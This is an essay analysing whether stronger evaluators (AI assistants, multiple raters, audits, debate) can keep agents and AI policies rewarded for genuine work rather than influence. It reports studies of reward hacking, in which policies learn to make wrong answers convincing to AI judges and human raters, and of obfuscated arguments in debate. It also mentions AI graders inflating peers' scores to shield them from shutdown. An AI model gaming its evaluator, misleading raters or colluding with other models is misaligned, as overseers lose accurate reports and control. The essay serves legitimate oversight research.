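# Whether strengthening evaluators restores the return to genuine work

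## How an agent divides effort between the work and its evaluator

In most jobs, and in much of the training of AI systems, one party does the work and another judges it. Economists call whoever does the work the agent, and whoever wants it done the principal. The principal often cannot inspect the work in full and relies on an evaluator (a manager, a panel, an AI system or some mixture) whose judgement decides what the agent earns. The agent can earn more through genuine work, which is effort that improves the outcome the principal wants, whether or not the evaluator notices. It can also earn more through influence, which is effort that raises the evaluator's judgement by more than it improves the work. Examples of influence include flattering the boss, favouring the tasks the boss sees, and writing an answer that reads as correct whether or not it is.

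Principals have long tried to protect themselves by strengthening the evaluator. They give it assistants, add more raters, hide the agent's identity or send in auditors. People disagree about how much this can help once agents become very skilled. Some expect better evaluators to make good work worthwhile again. Others expect agents to influence the new assistants or auditors instead. A third group would trust evaluators less and reduce what agents can gain by influencing them.

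### Influence activities

The vocabulary of influence activities comes from two economists, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, who wanted to explain why firms limit their own managers' discretion. Milgrom's *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design* (1988) argues that because changing jobs is costly, a manager's later decisions about postings or promotions can leave an employee better or worse off, and the contract usually offers no compensation. Where managers have discretion over such decisions, employees waste valuable time trying to sway them. Milgrom and Roberts's *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations* (1988) explains that these attempts can succeed because managers often depend on information from people with a stake in the outcome, who can shape what they pass on. On this account, influence comes from ordinary self-interest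 and doesn't require corrupt employees or foolish managers.

In *Bargaining Costs, Influence Costs, and the Organization of Economic Activity* (1990), Milgrom and Roberts include in influence costs the lost time, the worse decisions caused by distorted information, and the losses from the firm's own defences, such as a promotion rule that puts a less able person in a key post. Their example of lost time is a candidate for promotion who polishes credentials and neglects the current job.

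Milgrom and Roberts argue that a manager cannot credibly promise to ignore employees' efforts to look qualified. A firm might like to announce that it will promote whoever produces most, because that would make everyone work. But when the time comes to promote someone, the past year's output has already been produced, and the firm does better to choose whoever looks best qualified for the new post. Employees foresee this, so they put effort into polishing their credentials.

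Agents still try to influence an evaluator who can see through the attempt. *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries* (Powell, 2013) describes two managers who disagree about a decision. The one without authority can spend time shifting a signal that both will see. The one in charge knows this, estimates the shift and subtracts it. In equilibrium the estimate is right, so the shift neither informs nor deceives anyone. The manager without authority keeps up the effort because, if they stopped, the other would keep subtracting and would read the signal as less favourable than it is. Powell also finds that influence grows with the weight the decision maker puts on the signal, so the incentive to tamper is stronger when the evidence is more informative.

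Milgrom and Roberts divide the ways an employee can influence an evaluator into productive and unproductive kinds. *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2023), which reports a field experiment on such influence among Chinese civil servants, gives examples of both. Putting extra hours into tasks that the evaluator assigned or can easily observe is productive, because the work is useful. Making the evaluator's tea, collecting his children from school and bribing him are unproductive. In the model the paper uses, an hour on a visible task adds as much to the organisation's output as an hour on any other task, and an hour of flattery adds nothing, but visible work and flattery both raise the score the supervisor gives. With total time fixed, only flattery then reduces output. This seems to overstate the value of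 visible work, since an employee who concentrates on one supervisor's pet projects may neglect jobs that the organisation needs more, a concern the paper also reports.

Attempts to influence a manager are hard to observe in a real office because people hide them. In *On the Merit of Equal Pay*, Corgnet, Martin and colleagues (2015) built small laboratory firms, each with one manager and three employees. Employees could do a task, browse the internet or, in some sessions, spend time inflating the output that the manager saw. Employees used this last option widely, and when managers set pay at their own discretion, firms produced significantly less if the option was available. Corgnet and colleagues attribute the loss to managers tying pay less closely to performance figures they could no longer trust, which weakened the incentive to do the task. Employees inflated their figures even when everyone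 was paid equally and doing so could not win them a larger share. Corgnet and colleagues suggest that employees cared about how the manager ranked them.

### The same pressure without intent

An AI system can come under this pressure without any wish to please. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces answers, something scores them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. When there is no answer key, the scorer is often another language model, called an AI judge. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the judge receives the question, the answer and one criterion from a rubric, then returns "true" or "false". Each "true" earns the policy a set number of points. One training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question and, as *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*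 (2026) explains, learns from how their rewards compare. Suppose a policy gives eight wrong answers to a sum, and the judge accepts the three that set out their steps most confidently. Training then makes answers like those three more likely, because the procedure doesn't distinguish points earned by being right from points earned by looking right.

Researchers call the result reward hacking, meaning that reward rises without the improvement it was supposed to measure. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, gives an unusually clear example. A small language model answered grade-school maths problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained on pairs in which it had accepted one answer and rejected the other. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, but the share of answers that were correct, according to a key that neither the policy nor the judge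 saw, stayed near 0.20.

Two checks suggest that the reward caused the inflation. On a smaller set of problems, Zhou froze the original judge and showed it only wrong answers. It accepted 65% of them at first and 89% one round of training later, so the increase came from changes in the answers. Zhou also ran the same training with the answer key as the reward, and the inflation disappeared while accuracy rose slightly. The setting was deliberately harsh, since Zhou suppressed the policy's written reasoning to keep its accuracy low. When the policy could reason step by step, the gap between pass rate and accuracy fell from about 0.74 to around 0.1. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), which cites Zhou among others, lists the exploitation of a judge's false acceptances as a known hazard, alongside reward models' bias toward surface features such as length.

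An evaluator's score alone isn't enough to tell whether an agent has improved its work or learned to exploit the evaluator. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies reached almost the highest possible reward from the judges that trained them. A separate, stronger judge confirmed the progress of policies whose training judge reasoned before giving its verdict, but policies trained by a judge that didn't reason first showed severe reward hacking.

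In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the economics of incentives to AI. They take a trained model's "effort" to be a limited budget of computation that it divides among different aspects of quality. They assume only that the model behaves as if it were maximising something, which is how economists usually treat firms and shoppers.

### A model of the split

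Give the agent one unit of effort. It spends $x$ on the work and $u$ on influence, so that $x + u = 1$, and it chooses the split that maximises its score:

$$\text{score} = w\,a\sqrt{x} + m\,b\sqrt{u}$$

The agent's skill at the work is $a$, and its skill at influence is $b$. The strength of the evaluator's response to the work is $w$, and the strength of its response to influence is $m$. An evaluator who can't tell a sound proof from a broken one has a $w$ near zero, and one who is never swayed by a confident tone has a low $m$. The square roots represent diminishing returns, since the fourth hour on a report usually adds less than the first.

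A little more effort on the work adds $wa/(2\sqrt{x})$ to the score per unit, and a little more on influence adds $mb/(2\sqrt{u})$. If one of these is larger, the agent gains by moving effort towards it, and the gain there shrinks as effort piles up. The agent stops when the two are equal. Setting them equal gives $\sqrt{x/u} = wa/mb$, and so

$$\frac{x}{u} = \left(\frac{wa}{mb}\right)^2$$

The ratio inside the brackets is the return to genuine work. It is what a unit of effort on the work earns, divided by what the same effort on influence earns, when the agent starts from an even split. Because the ratio is squared, an agent facing a return of 2 puts four times as much effort into the work as into influence.

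The numbers below are purely illustrative. All four cases have $w = 1$, and the quality of the work is $a\sqrt{x}$.

| Case | $a$ | $b$ | $m$ | Effort on the work | Quality of the work | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 80% | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| Both skills double | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 80% | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Work skill doubles, influence skill triples | 2 | 3 | 1/2 | 64% | 1.60 | 2.50 |
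| The same agent, less gullible evaluator | 2 | 3 | 1/3 | 80% | 1.79 | 2.24 |

When skill at the work doubles and skill at influence triples, the share of effort on the work drops from 80% to 64%, and $m$ has to fall from 1/2 to 1/3 to bring it back to 80%. The work still improves from 0.89 to 1.60 because the agent is so much more able, so a principal who looked only at results might see nothing wrong. But the same agent would have delivered 1.79 to a less gullible evaluator, with $m$ at 1/3. The score, however, is highest, at 2.50, in the case where the agent puts the most effort into influence.

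### What keeping pace requires

If both skills, $a$ and $b$, grow by the same factor, the factor cancels and the split of effort doesn't change. An evaluator that never improves will then do as well as before. So growth in agents' capabilities doesn't by itself imply that evaluators will do worse. They do worse when skill at influence grows faster than skill at the work, as in Zhou's experiment, where accuracy didn't improve but wrong answers became more convincing.

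An evaluator keeps pace when $w/m$ rises as fast as $b/a$. In the example, $b/a$ rises by half, from 1 to 1.5, so $w/m$ must also rise by half, from 2 to 3. Either a fall in $m$ to 1/3 or a rise in $w$ to 1.5 would achieve this. An evaluator can therefore improve and still fall behind. If $w$ had risen by only a fifth, the share of effort on the work would have fallen to 72%.

Some changes that seem to make an evaluator tougher do not affect how the agent divides its effort. Raising the stakes multiplies $w$ and $m$ by the same factor, so their ratio does not change. Marking everyone down by a fixed amount, on the assumption that everyone exaggerates, only subtracts a constant from the score, so the agent's best choice stays the same, which is Powell's point in a simpler setting. Reading more carefully may not help either if the agent controls what the report contains, because $m$ can then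 rise along with $w$.

The percentages depend on the square roots, but the condition for keeping pace is the same for any power between 0 and 1. If returns diminish more slowly, with a power of 3/4 instead of the square root, the exponent in the formula becomes 4, and the shares in the example become 94% at the start and 76% after the skills have grown. If returns don't diminish at all, the agent puts all its effort into whichever activity has the higher return, and a small change in the evaluator can switch it from all work to all influence. With the square root, the agent puts some effort into influence whenever $m$ is above zero, though only about 1% when $m = 0.1$ and skills are equal.

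The model also assumes that the agent cares only about its score, though many people and perhaps some AI systems care about more than that. Wang and Huang allow for an agent that puts some weight on the principal's real objective, and they propose estimating that weight by comparing the agent's behavior with and without evaluation. Suppose the agent in the example cares equally about its score and the quality of the work. The share of its effort that goes to the work then starts at 94% and falls to 88% once its skills have grown. Caring about the work raises this share and makes it fall less, but it still falls if influence becomes the faster-growing skill.

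Two simplifications are more doubtful. The model fixes total effort, but the employees in Corgnet and colleagues' study could stop working and browse the internet, so an evaluator with weak incentives may get less of both kinds of effort. The model also uses a single $m$ for every way of swaying the evaluator. A real agent has several, and blocking one may shift effort to another. Similarly, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, found that higher pay for one task draws attention away from the others.

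Principals have four main ways of strengthening an evaluator, and each aims at a different part of the ratio $w/m$, or at the same part by a different route:

- AI assistance aims at $w$. An assistant that finds errors, or checks claims the evaluator has no time to check, makes the score follow the work more closely.
- Several independent raters aim at $m$, because a favour or a turn of phrase that wins over one of them may do nothing for the others.
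- Blinding also aims at $m$, by hiding from the evaluator the name, reputation or other features through which influence works.
- Audit, a later and closer check on some of the cases, lowers $m$ if the agent expects to lose what it gained by influence, and raises $w$ if the auditor's own look at the work feeds back into the reward.

None of the four does anything directly to $a$ or $b$, which depend on the agent's talent and training.

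## The case that better evaluators make genuine work pay again

Optimists about evaluation think that $w/m$, the evaluator's response to the work relative to its response to influence, can rise at least as fast as agents' skill at influence. Most of them train AI systems and can redesign the evaluator as often as they like. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that problems of agents gaming a badly specified reward are "in principle solvable by improving the reward model", meaning the model that learns from users' feedback and supplies the reward. They added that whether this works in practice is one of the biggest open questions about their approach and possibly its greatest weakness.

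### Fewer errors leave less to gain

Influence earns something only where the evaluator can be wrong. Suppose an agent answers questions and gets a fraction $p$ of them right. The evaluator accepts right answers with probability $t$ and wrong answers with probability $f$, so the agent's average score is

$$pt + (1-p)f$$

The agent gains $t - f$ by turning a wrong answer into a right one. It can also raise its score by making wrong answers more convincing, which raises $f$, unless nothing it writes can change $f$. A rise in $f$ also shrinks $t - f$, so the more convincing the agent's wrong answers become, the less it gains by being right.

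Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured $f$ for human evaluators before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, then the usual way to train language models. In this method, the policy trains against a reward model fitted to people's ratings. One of their policies answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs. Because too few human ratings of programs existed, it was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, as a stand-in for a hurried human check. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more for judging correctly.

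| Reward in training | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. If the evaluators in the first row had decided the reward and had accepted every right answer, correcting a wrong answer would have raised its chance of acceptance by 59 percentage points before training but only 35 afterwards. The evaluators were not putting in less effort, since they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, although the policy had never seen those tests.

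These models were small and are now several generations old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones. The control experiment matters more for the optimists' argument. Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a correct reward, which rewarded an answer only if it matched the key and a program only if it passed the full set of tests. People then judged the results on 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, and false acceptances rose much less than they had under the flawed rewards. Approval rose only slightly or fell, partly because training did not reward the question-answering policy for better explanations and evaluators often marked its answers "unsure".

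The control changed the reward in training, but human evaluators were in principle no harder to fool than in the main experiment, so errors in the reward seem to have driven most of the effect. Zhou's answer-key control, described earlier, suggests the same. But Wen and colleagues could supply a correct reward only because they already had the answers, and someone with the answers hardly needs an evaluator. The control also compares a flawed reward with a perfect one, so it provides little evidence about a reward with half as many flaws. An agent that searches for errors might earn almost as much reward from a few reliable ones as from many.

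Leike and colleagues propose correcting the remaining errors as the agent finds them. In earlier experiments with Atari games, agents had learned to exploit frozen reward models. If users keep giving feedback during training, they can penalise each new exploit and the reward model can learn from it. This is a sensible approach to exploits that users recognise, but the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study mostly failed to recognise them.

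### Checking is often easier than producing

Evaluators don't have to be as skilled as the agents they judge if judging is the easier job. Leike and colleagues base their approach on the explicit assumption that for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". Their clearest example is finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once. With known methods this can take time that grows exponentially with the number of towns, but anyone can check a proposed trip by following it. An evaluator who could never find such a trip can still reward only valid ones, however confidently an invalid one is presented. Leike and colleagues also point to peer review, where assessing a piece of research is often much easier than doing it.

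They concede that the assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, where judging a bare "yes" may be as hard as answering the question. Their remedy is to ask for an explanation as well, since checking an explanation is usually easier than producing one. Results from Wen and colleagues make this remedy look less reliable. Their question-answering policy chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and it influenced evaluators through the argument. After training, the policy invented more convincing evidence, quoted the passage selectively and contradicted itself less often when defending a wrong answer. An explanation helps an evaluator who has the time and knowledge to check it, but it also makes it easier for the agent to persuade one who doesn't. So it isn't enough for checking an explanation to be easier than producing one; it has to be easy enough for the evaluator who will actually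 do it.

Work such as a legal contract or a large program poses a further difficulty. One flaw can spoil it, and an evaluator who reads the whole thing without noticing the flaw has no sign that anything is wrong. Someone else may have to point out the flaw, but the evaluator can then find it easy to judge.

### An evaluator that improves with the agent

More capable AI makes the agent more skilled at both the work and influence. Optimists point out that the evaluator can use the same technology, so $w$ can rise too. Leike and colleagues turn this into a procedure called recursive reward modelling. Users first train an agent on a task they can judge unaided. That agent then helps them judge a second agent on a harder task, and so on. To judge an AI that writes fantasy novels, for example, users might use assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop.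 Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel, and users can train the assistants in the same way.

The procedure depends on the assistants covering every part of the evaluation. If no assistant checks whether the ending makes sense, the novelist can neglect the ending without penalty. The procedure also depends on keeping the assistants' errors small. Leike and colleagues leave open whether one assistant's mistakes lead to larger ones in the next agent or whether other assistants, trained to look for mistakes, can reduce them.

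Google DeepMind calls the general aim amplified oversight. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) aims for evaluations as good as those of a person who understood all the reasons behind an AI system's output and could reflect on them without limit. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes methods for this, including giving human raters an AI assistant and sending each case to whichever rater, human or AI, is more likely to judge it correctly.

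An assistant from the previous generation may miss a newer agent's mistakes. One way to close this gap is debate. Shah and colleagues suggest training two copies of a model to point out flaws in each other's output to a human judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, think debate is more likely than alternative remedies to keep working as models improve, because the model being trained helps the judge. Debate also has the most developed theory of any version of the optimists' case.

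### How debate is supposed to favour honesty

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems compete in a zero-sum debate before a judge weaker than either. In the basic version, both systems answer a question and may give the same answer. In the easiest version to picture, one system produces a piece of work and the other criticizes it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. The author submits a large change to a program, and the critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The author traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The critic disputes one step, a call to a library of standard code, claiming that the library doesn't behave as the author says. The author cites the library's documentation, and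 the critic replies that it describes a different version from the one in use. The author loses if the critic is right about the version, which the judge can look up without understanding the whole change.

When a critic attacks a point, an honest author can defend it with the truth, but a dishonest author needs a new lie that fits everything else the judge can check. Under the rules, one refuted claim is enough to lose, however persuasive the author's other claims were. Critics who invent flaws run the same risk, because the author can refute them. Irving and colleagues hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but they say that only experiments can settle whether this holds in a given setting. If it does, an author who expects a good critic does best by submitting work with no flaws to find.

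Their example of counting primes shows how much work this can save the judge. Suppose the author says that there are 78,499 primes up to a million, which is one too many. The critic objects, and the author must say how many lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. The two figures have to add up to 78,499, so at least one is false. The critic names the false one, and the author has to split that half in the same way. After about twenty splits a single number is left, so the judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime, rather than test a million numbers.

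Irving and colleagues generalise this with the classes into which computer scientists sort problems by difficulty. They replace the human judge with a procedure $H$ whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, or "polynomially". A judge who works alone can solve the problems in the class P. A judge who checks one agent's proposed answer can handle NP, which includes the round-trip problem. Now let a critic reply. For a question $q$, an author who says $x$ has a winning case if the judge accepts it whatever the critic's reply $y$ may be:

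$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\; H(q,x,y) = 1$$

Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe this class is much larger than NP. By the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge before whom perfect play gives the right answer.

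So in principle, a weak judge doesn't have to limit how hard a question the debaters can settle. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and never make a bad move, and that the judge applies the rules correctly and gets the last small step right. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity classes only an analogy.

People may not meet that condition. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because one already agrees with its conclusion. They argue that once a judge is reliable enough, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can achieve, but that nobody knows whether people are that reliable. Shah and colleagues concede that people may be systematically biased even about fairly simple questions, and suggest modelling these biases to correct for them.

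Debate keeps the number of human judgements small. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for any problem debate can decide, the number of places in the transcript the judge has to check need only grow logarithmically with the problem's size. This makes careful judging practical, but it also means the outcome of the debate depends heavily on a few judgements. If people reliably get one kind of step wrong, a dishonest debater gains by steering the argument towards steps of that kind.

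The 2018 paper reports one small experiment in which nobody could forge the evidence shown to the judge. The judge, a program that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit, recognised the digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest player and a liar each named a digit and then took turns revealing pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. That figure fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name a digit first, so some of the honest player's advantage came from making the liar commit to an answer.

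### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting debate, the critic always knew which half of the range contained the false count, but a real critic may not know where the error is. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem.

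Prime numbers again give the simplest case. Take a very large number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find its factors. A dishonest author claims that it is prime, splits the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. The critic knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which. Whichever range the critic challenges, the author splits it again, and the debate will almost certainly end on a number that really isn't a factor. The author then wins, even though both debaters know that the original number isn't prime.

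The judge in this case makes no mistake about any step. Every step of an honest argument is true, but so is nearly every step the judge checks in an obfuscated one. Giving the author and the critic equal abilities doesn't help either, because hiding a flaw here takes far less computation than finding it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that the earlier hope for debate had been too optimistic. They wrote that with debaters of limited power, one can essentially trust only conclusions the debaters have the computing resources to verify.

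One reply is to make the author write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest side needs little more computation than solving the problem takes, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the computation is. For a contract, people might judge a handful of sentences, but the author still has to produce the complete argument. For a large program, that would mean documentation detailed enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance.

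Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the debates short but changes the critic's job. The critic first estimates how likely the author's conclusion is to be true. The author splits the question into a few smaller claims, and the critic gives a probability for each. The author must then choose a claim whose probability is wrong, say whether it is too high or too low, and continue the debate on that claim. The author's reward depends on the size of the error and on whether the author named its direction correctly. At the last step, human judgement replaces the critic's estimates.

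Suppose the author makes four claims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The critic gives each claim a one-in-four chance of being false. Whichever claim the author picks is probably true, so the critic is off by only a quarter. If the author does the same with that claim, the critic is off by a sixteenth. The critic doesn't need to find the flaw. It can keep estimating that the large number is probably not prime, and the author, who can't find the flaw either, has no reliable way to exploit the critic's uncertainty.

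Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy the author adopts, some critic can match the author on average using a comparable amount of computation. Three of the researchers found and corrected an error in an earlier version of the main theorem. The computation the critic needs rises exponentially with the number of claims in each split, so the author has to divide the argument into only a few parts at a time. The proof also assumes that the human judgement at the last step is correct.

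This protection also restricts honest authors. A critic can now defeat an argument by expressing a little doubt about many of its parts, so an honest author is sure of winning only with what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument, whose conclusion hardly changes when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the majority still favours the drug even if a sixth of all the studies turn out to be worthless. But in a proof with a hundred indispensable steps, a 1% doubt about each step could, in the worst case, make it certain that one of them is wrong. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. An agent whose best work takes that form would get little reward for it unless it could find a more stable way to make the same case.

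## The case that influence moves to whatever strengthens the evaluator

Debate strengthens a judge by adding a critic, but the judge then depends on the critic to find the flaws. Pessimists about evaluation think every such addition gives the agent a new target. An assistant, a second rater or an auditor has its own weaknesses, and a skilled agent can learn to exploit them. Pessimists also think any evaluation leaves part of the work unmeasured, so an agent can always save effort there and spend it on work that raises the score. If they are right, a principal who closes one channel of influence mainly causes relocation, the movement of influence to another channel.

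### Effort leaves what nobody measures

The older claim, about unmeasured work, comes from the economics of pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom begin with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills in the test.

In the starkest case in Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper, a homeowner hires a contractor to remodel a house. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. An hour spent on any of these takes the contractor the same effort. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour spent on speed earn more than an hour spent on care, so the contractor puts all his time into speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done with no care at all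 is worthless, so the bonus makes the whole job worthless. A fixed price works better because the contractor gains nothing by favouring speed. Most people will do some work without extra pay, so he still puts in a reasonable number of hours and divides them as the homeowner asks.

The bonus for punctuality would backfire even if the homeowner could time the job to the minute, because whether to reward one task depends on how well the evaluator can measure the tasks that compete with it. A school could double the accuracy of its basic skills test and get worse teaching if the head responded by tying more pay to the results. A head who foresaw this could leave pay alone and avoid the harm, but the better test would still do little good while everything else stayed unmeasured. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing the job where possible, with strong incentives for a worker who does the easily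 measured tasks and weak ones for another who does the rest.

### When the supervisor sides with the supervised

An evaluator who measures the work well may still not report it honestly. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a principal hires a supervisor to report on an agent. In the paper's example, a factory worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and a production engineer inspects a sample. The owner sees only that the parts arrive.

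If the owner can observe every payment between the worker and the engineer, he can give the engineer a fixed salary, which leaves the engineer no reason to lie, and pay the worker less for each fault the engineer reports. The owner is then as well informed as if he had inspected the sample himself.

Suppose instead that the worker can do the engineer favours that the owner can't see. The worker loses money on each reported fault, and the engineer loses nothing by leaving one out, so both gain if the worker shares the saving. The owner could pay the engineer for each fault he reports, but the two can pool their earnings and choose whichever report brings in the most. In this extreme case the reports become worthless, and the owner would do better not to hire the engineer. Tirole adds that the engineer is still of some use if the owner eventually observes something related to quality and can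 tie the engineer's pay to it.

The favours are usually non-monetary. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in two French public organisations mostly sided with their employees, so managers learned little from them about what happened in the workshops. Such loyalty grows over time, which may explain why organisations bring in outside consultants and move officials between posts.

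An AI judge can be biased towards an agent without receiving any favour from it. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. One judge rated a small model from its own family 71% correct when its actual accuracy was 41%, and a model from another family 67% correct when its actual accuracy was 51%. The tendency was stronger in small judges but remained significant in the best ones.

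Assessments of research plans show a similar pattern. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), human reviewers gave AI-written and human-written proposals about the same score, roughly 3.5. Two AI reviewers scored the human-written proposals similarly but gave the AI-written ones between about 4.2 and 4.5. Both preferred ChatGPT's proposals, so they weren't simply favouring models from their own maker. The scores alone don't show who was right, since the AI reviewers may have noticed merits that people missed. But if the AI reviewers were wrong, an applicant could gain most of a point by letting a model write the proposal.

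Some AI evaluators may even act on behalf of the systems they judge. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports tests in which models acted to protect other models without being asked. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes graders that inflated weak peers' scores to save them from shutdown.

These biases existed before any agent tried to exploit them. They matter more when an AI judge supplies the training reward, because training then reinforces whatever behaviour the judge scores highly.

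### A theorem about unmeasured quality

Wang and Huang prove a version of the multitask argument for AI. They assume that output quality has several dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity, and that the evaluation covers fewer of them than the principal cares about. They also assume that more effort on a dimension always improves it, with diminishing returns.

Let $v_i$ be the value the principal puts on dimension $i$, and $r_i$ the weight the evaluation gives it. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 describes how far the evaluation drives the agent, as opposed to the principal's real goal. The agent then behaves as if each dimension had this effective weight:

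$$\tilde v_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)v_i & \text{if the evaluation covers dimension } i\\ (1-\lambda)v_i & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

The proof compares these weights with the true ones using the ratio $\tilde v_i / v_i$, which is $1-\lambda$ for every unmeasured dimension and larger for every measured one. The agent divides its effort so that a little more would be worth the same on every dimension by its own weights, while an ideal agent would do this with the principal's weights. Suppose the real agent put as much effort as the ideal one into an unmeasured dimension. Since every measured dimension carries more weight relative to its true value, the agent would have to put more than the ideal amount into each of those, and the total would exceed its computation budget. So whenever both agents put some effort into every dimension, the real one puts too little into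 the unmeasured ones. Because only one division of effort is best, the principal gets less than the best possible result.

The same ratio helps predict which qualities an agent will overdo. If raters can't tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a pleasing wrong one, the reward gives more weight to pleasing people than the principal would, and the model becomes sycophantic.

Unlike the contractor, this agent still puts some effort into the unmeasured dimensions, because it cares somewhat about the principal's goal and effort on each dimension has diminishing returns. The principal's loss depends on the parameters. Suppose the principal values three dimensions equally, returns follow a square root, and the agent puts 90% of its weight on the evaluation ($\lambda = 0.9$). If the evaluation covers one dimension and weights it correctly, the principal gets about 69% of the best possible value.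 Covering two raises this to 86%, and covering all three raises it to 100%.

The theorem therefore shows that some distortion remains as long as a dimension is missing, but strengthening the evaluator could still reduce it. Wang and Huang write that when an agent takes the evaluation as given, the principal can improve outcomes by covering more dimensions. In their abstract, they call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug", which is true only in the sense that such repairs can't remove all of it.

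Covering more dimensions can also make things worse if the weights are badly wrong. In the same example, if the evaluation covers a second dimension but weights it ten times too heavily, the principal gets 64%, less than with one dimension measured well.

### Why one score could be enough

Wang and Huang argue that an evaluator can't avoid the theorem's result by giving the finished work a single overall score instead of listing its dimensions. They say a single score loses the most information because it compresses every dimension into one number, so the agent can improve only in the one direction that raises the score, and everything else goes uncontrolled.

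This answer doesn't work, because the principal's objective in their model is also a single number, the sum of $v_i$ times the quality of each dimension. If the evaluator's score is exactly that sum, then $r_i = v_i$ for every dimension, the effective weight becomes $\lambda v_i + (1-\lambda)v_i = v_i$, and the distortion disappears. The agent still has only one direction to improve in, which is now the direction the principal wants. Any change in quality that leaves the score the same also leaves the principal equally well off.

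The mistake comes from treating a single-number score as though it measured only one dimension. The theorem's proof depends on some dimensions having no effect on the score, but a single number can reflect all of them. With square-root returns, the share of the best possible value that the principal gets is the cosine of the angle between the vector of effective weights and the vector of true weights. That angle can be zero even when there is only one score, and it can still be large when there are twenty.

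A score with the right weights is hard to build. A judge who can't recognise a security flaw in a program gives security a weight of zero, whether the judge fills in a form or offers an overall impression. The main difficulty is therefore what the judge can perceive, and optimists hope that assistants and critics will help with this.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that bears on both sides of this dispute. The researchers trained a small language model to answer medical and science questions. The reward came from an AI judge that marked each answer against a rubric written for the question. Some runs used a weaker judge and others a stronger one. Three frontier models then compared the answers from before and after training, first with the rubric and then without it.

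Even when the model was trained with the stronger judge, the panel's preference depended on whether it used the rubric. On medical questions, it preferred the trained model 85.8% of the time with the rubric, but preferred the original model 78.4% of the time without it. Without the rubric, the panel rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points more complete on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 points less accurate, 1.10 less relevant and 2.91 less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% checked whether claims were true or penalised what shouldn't be there.

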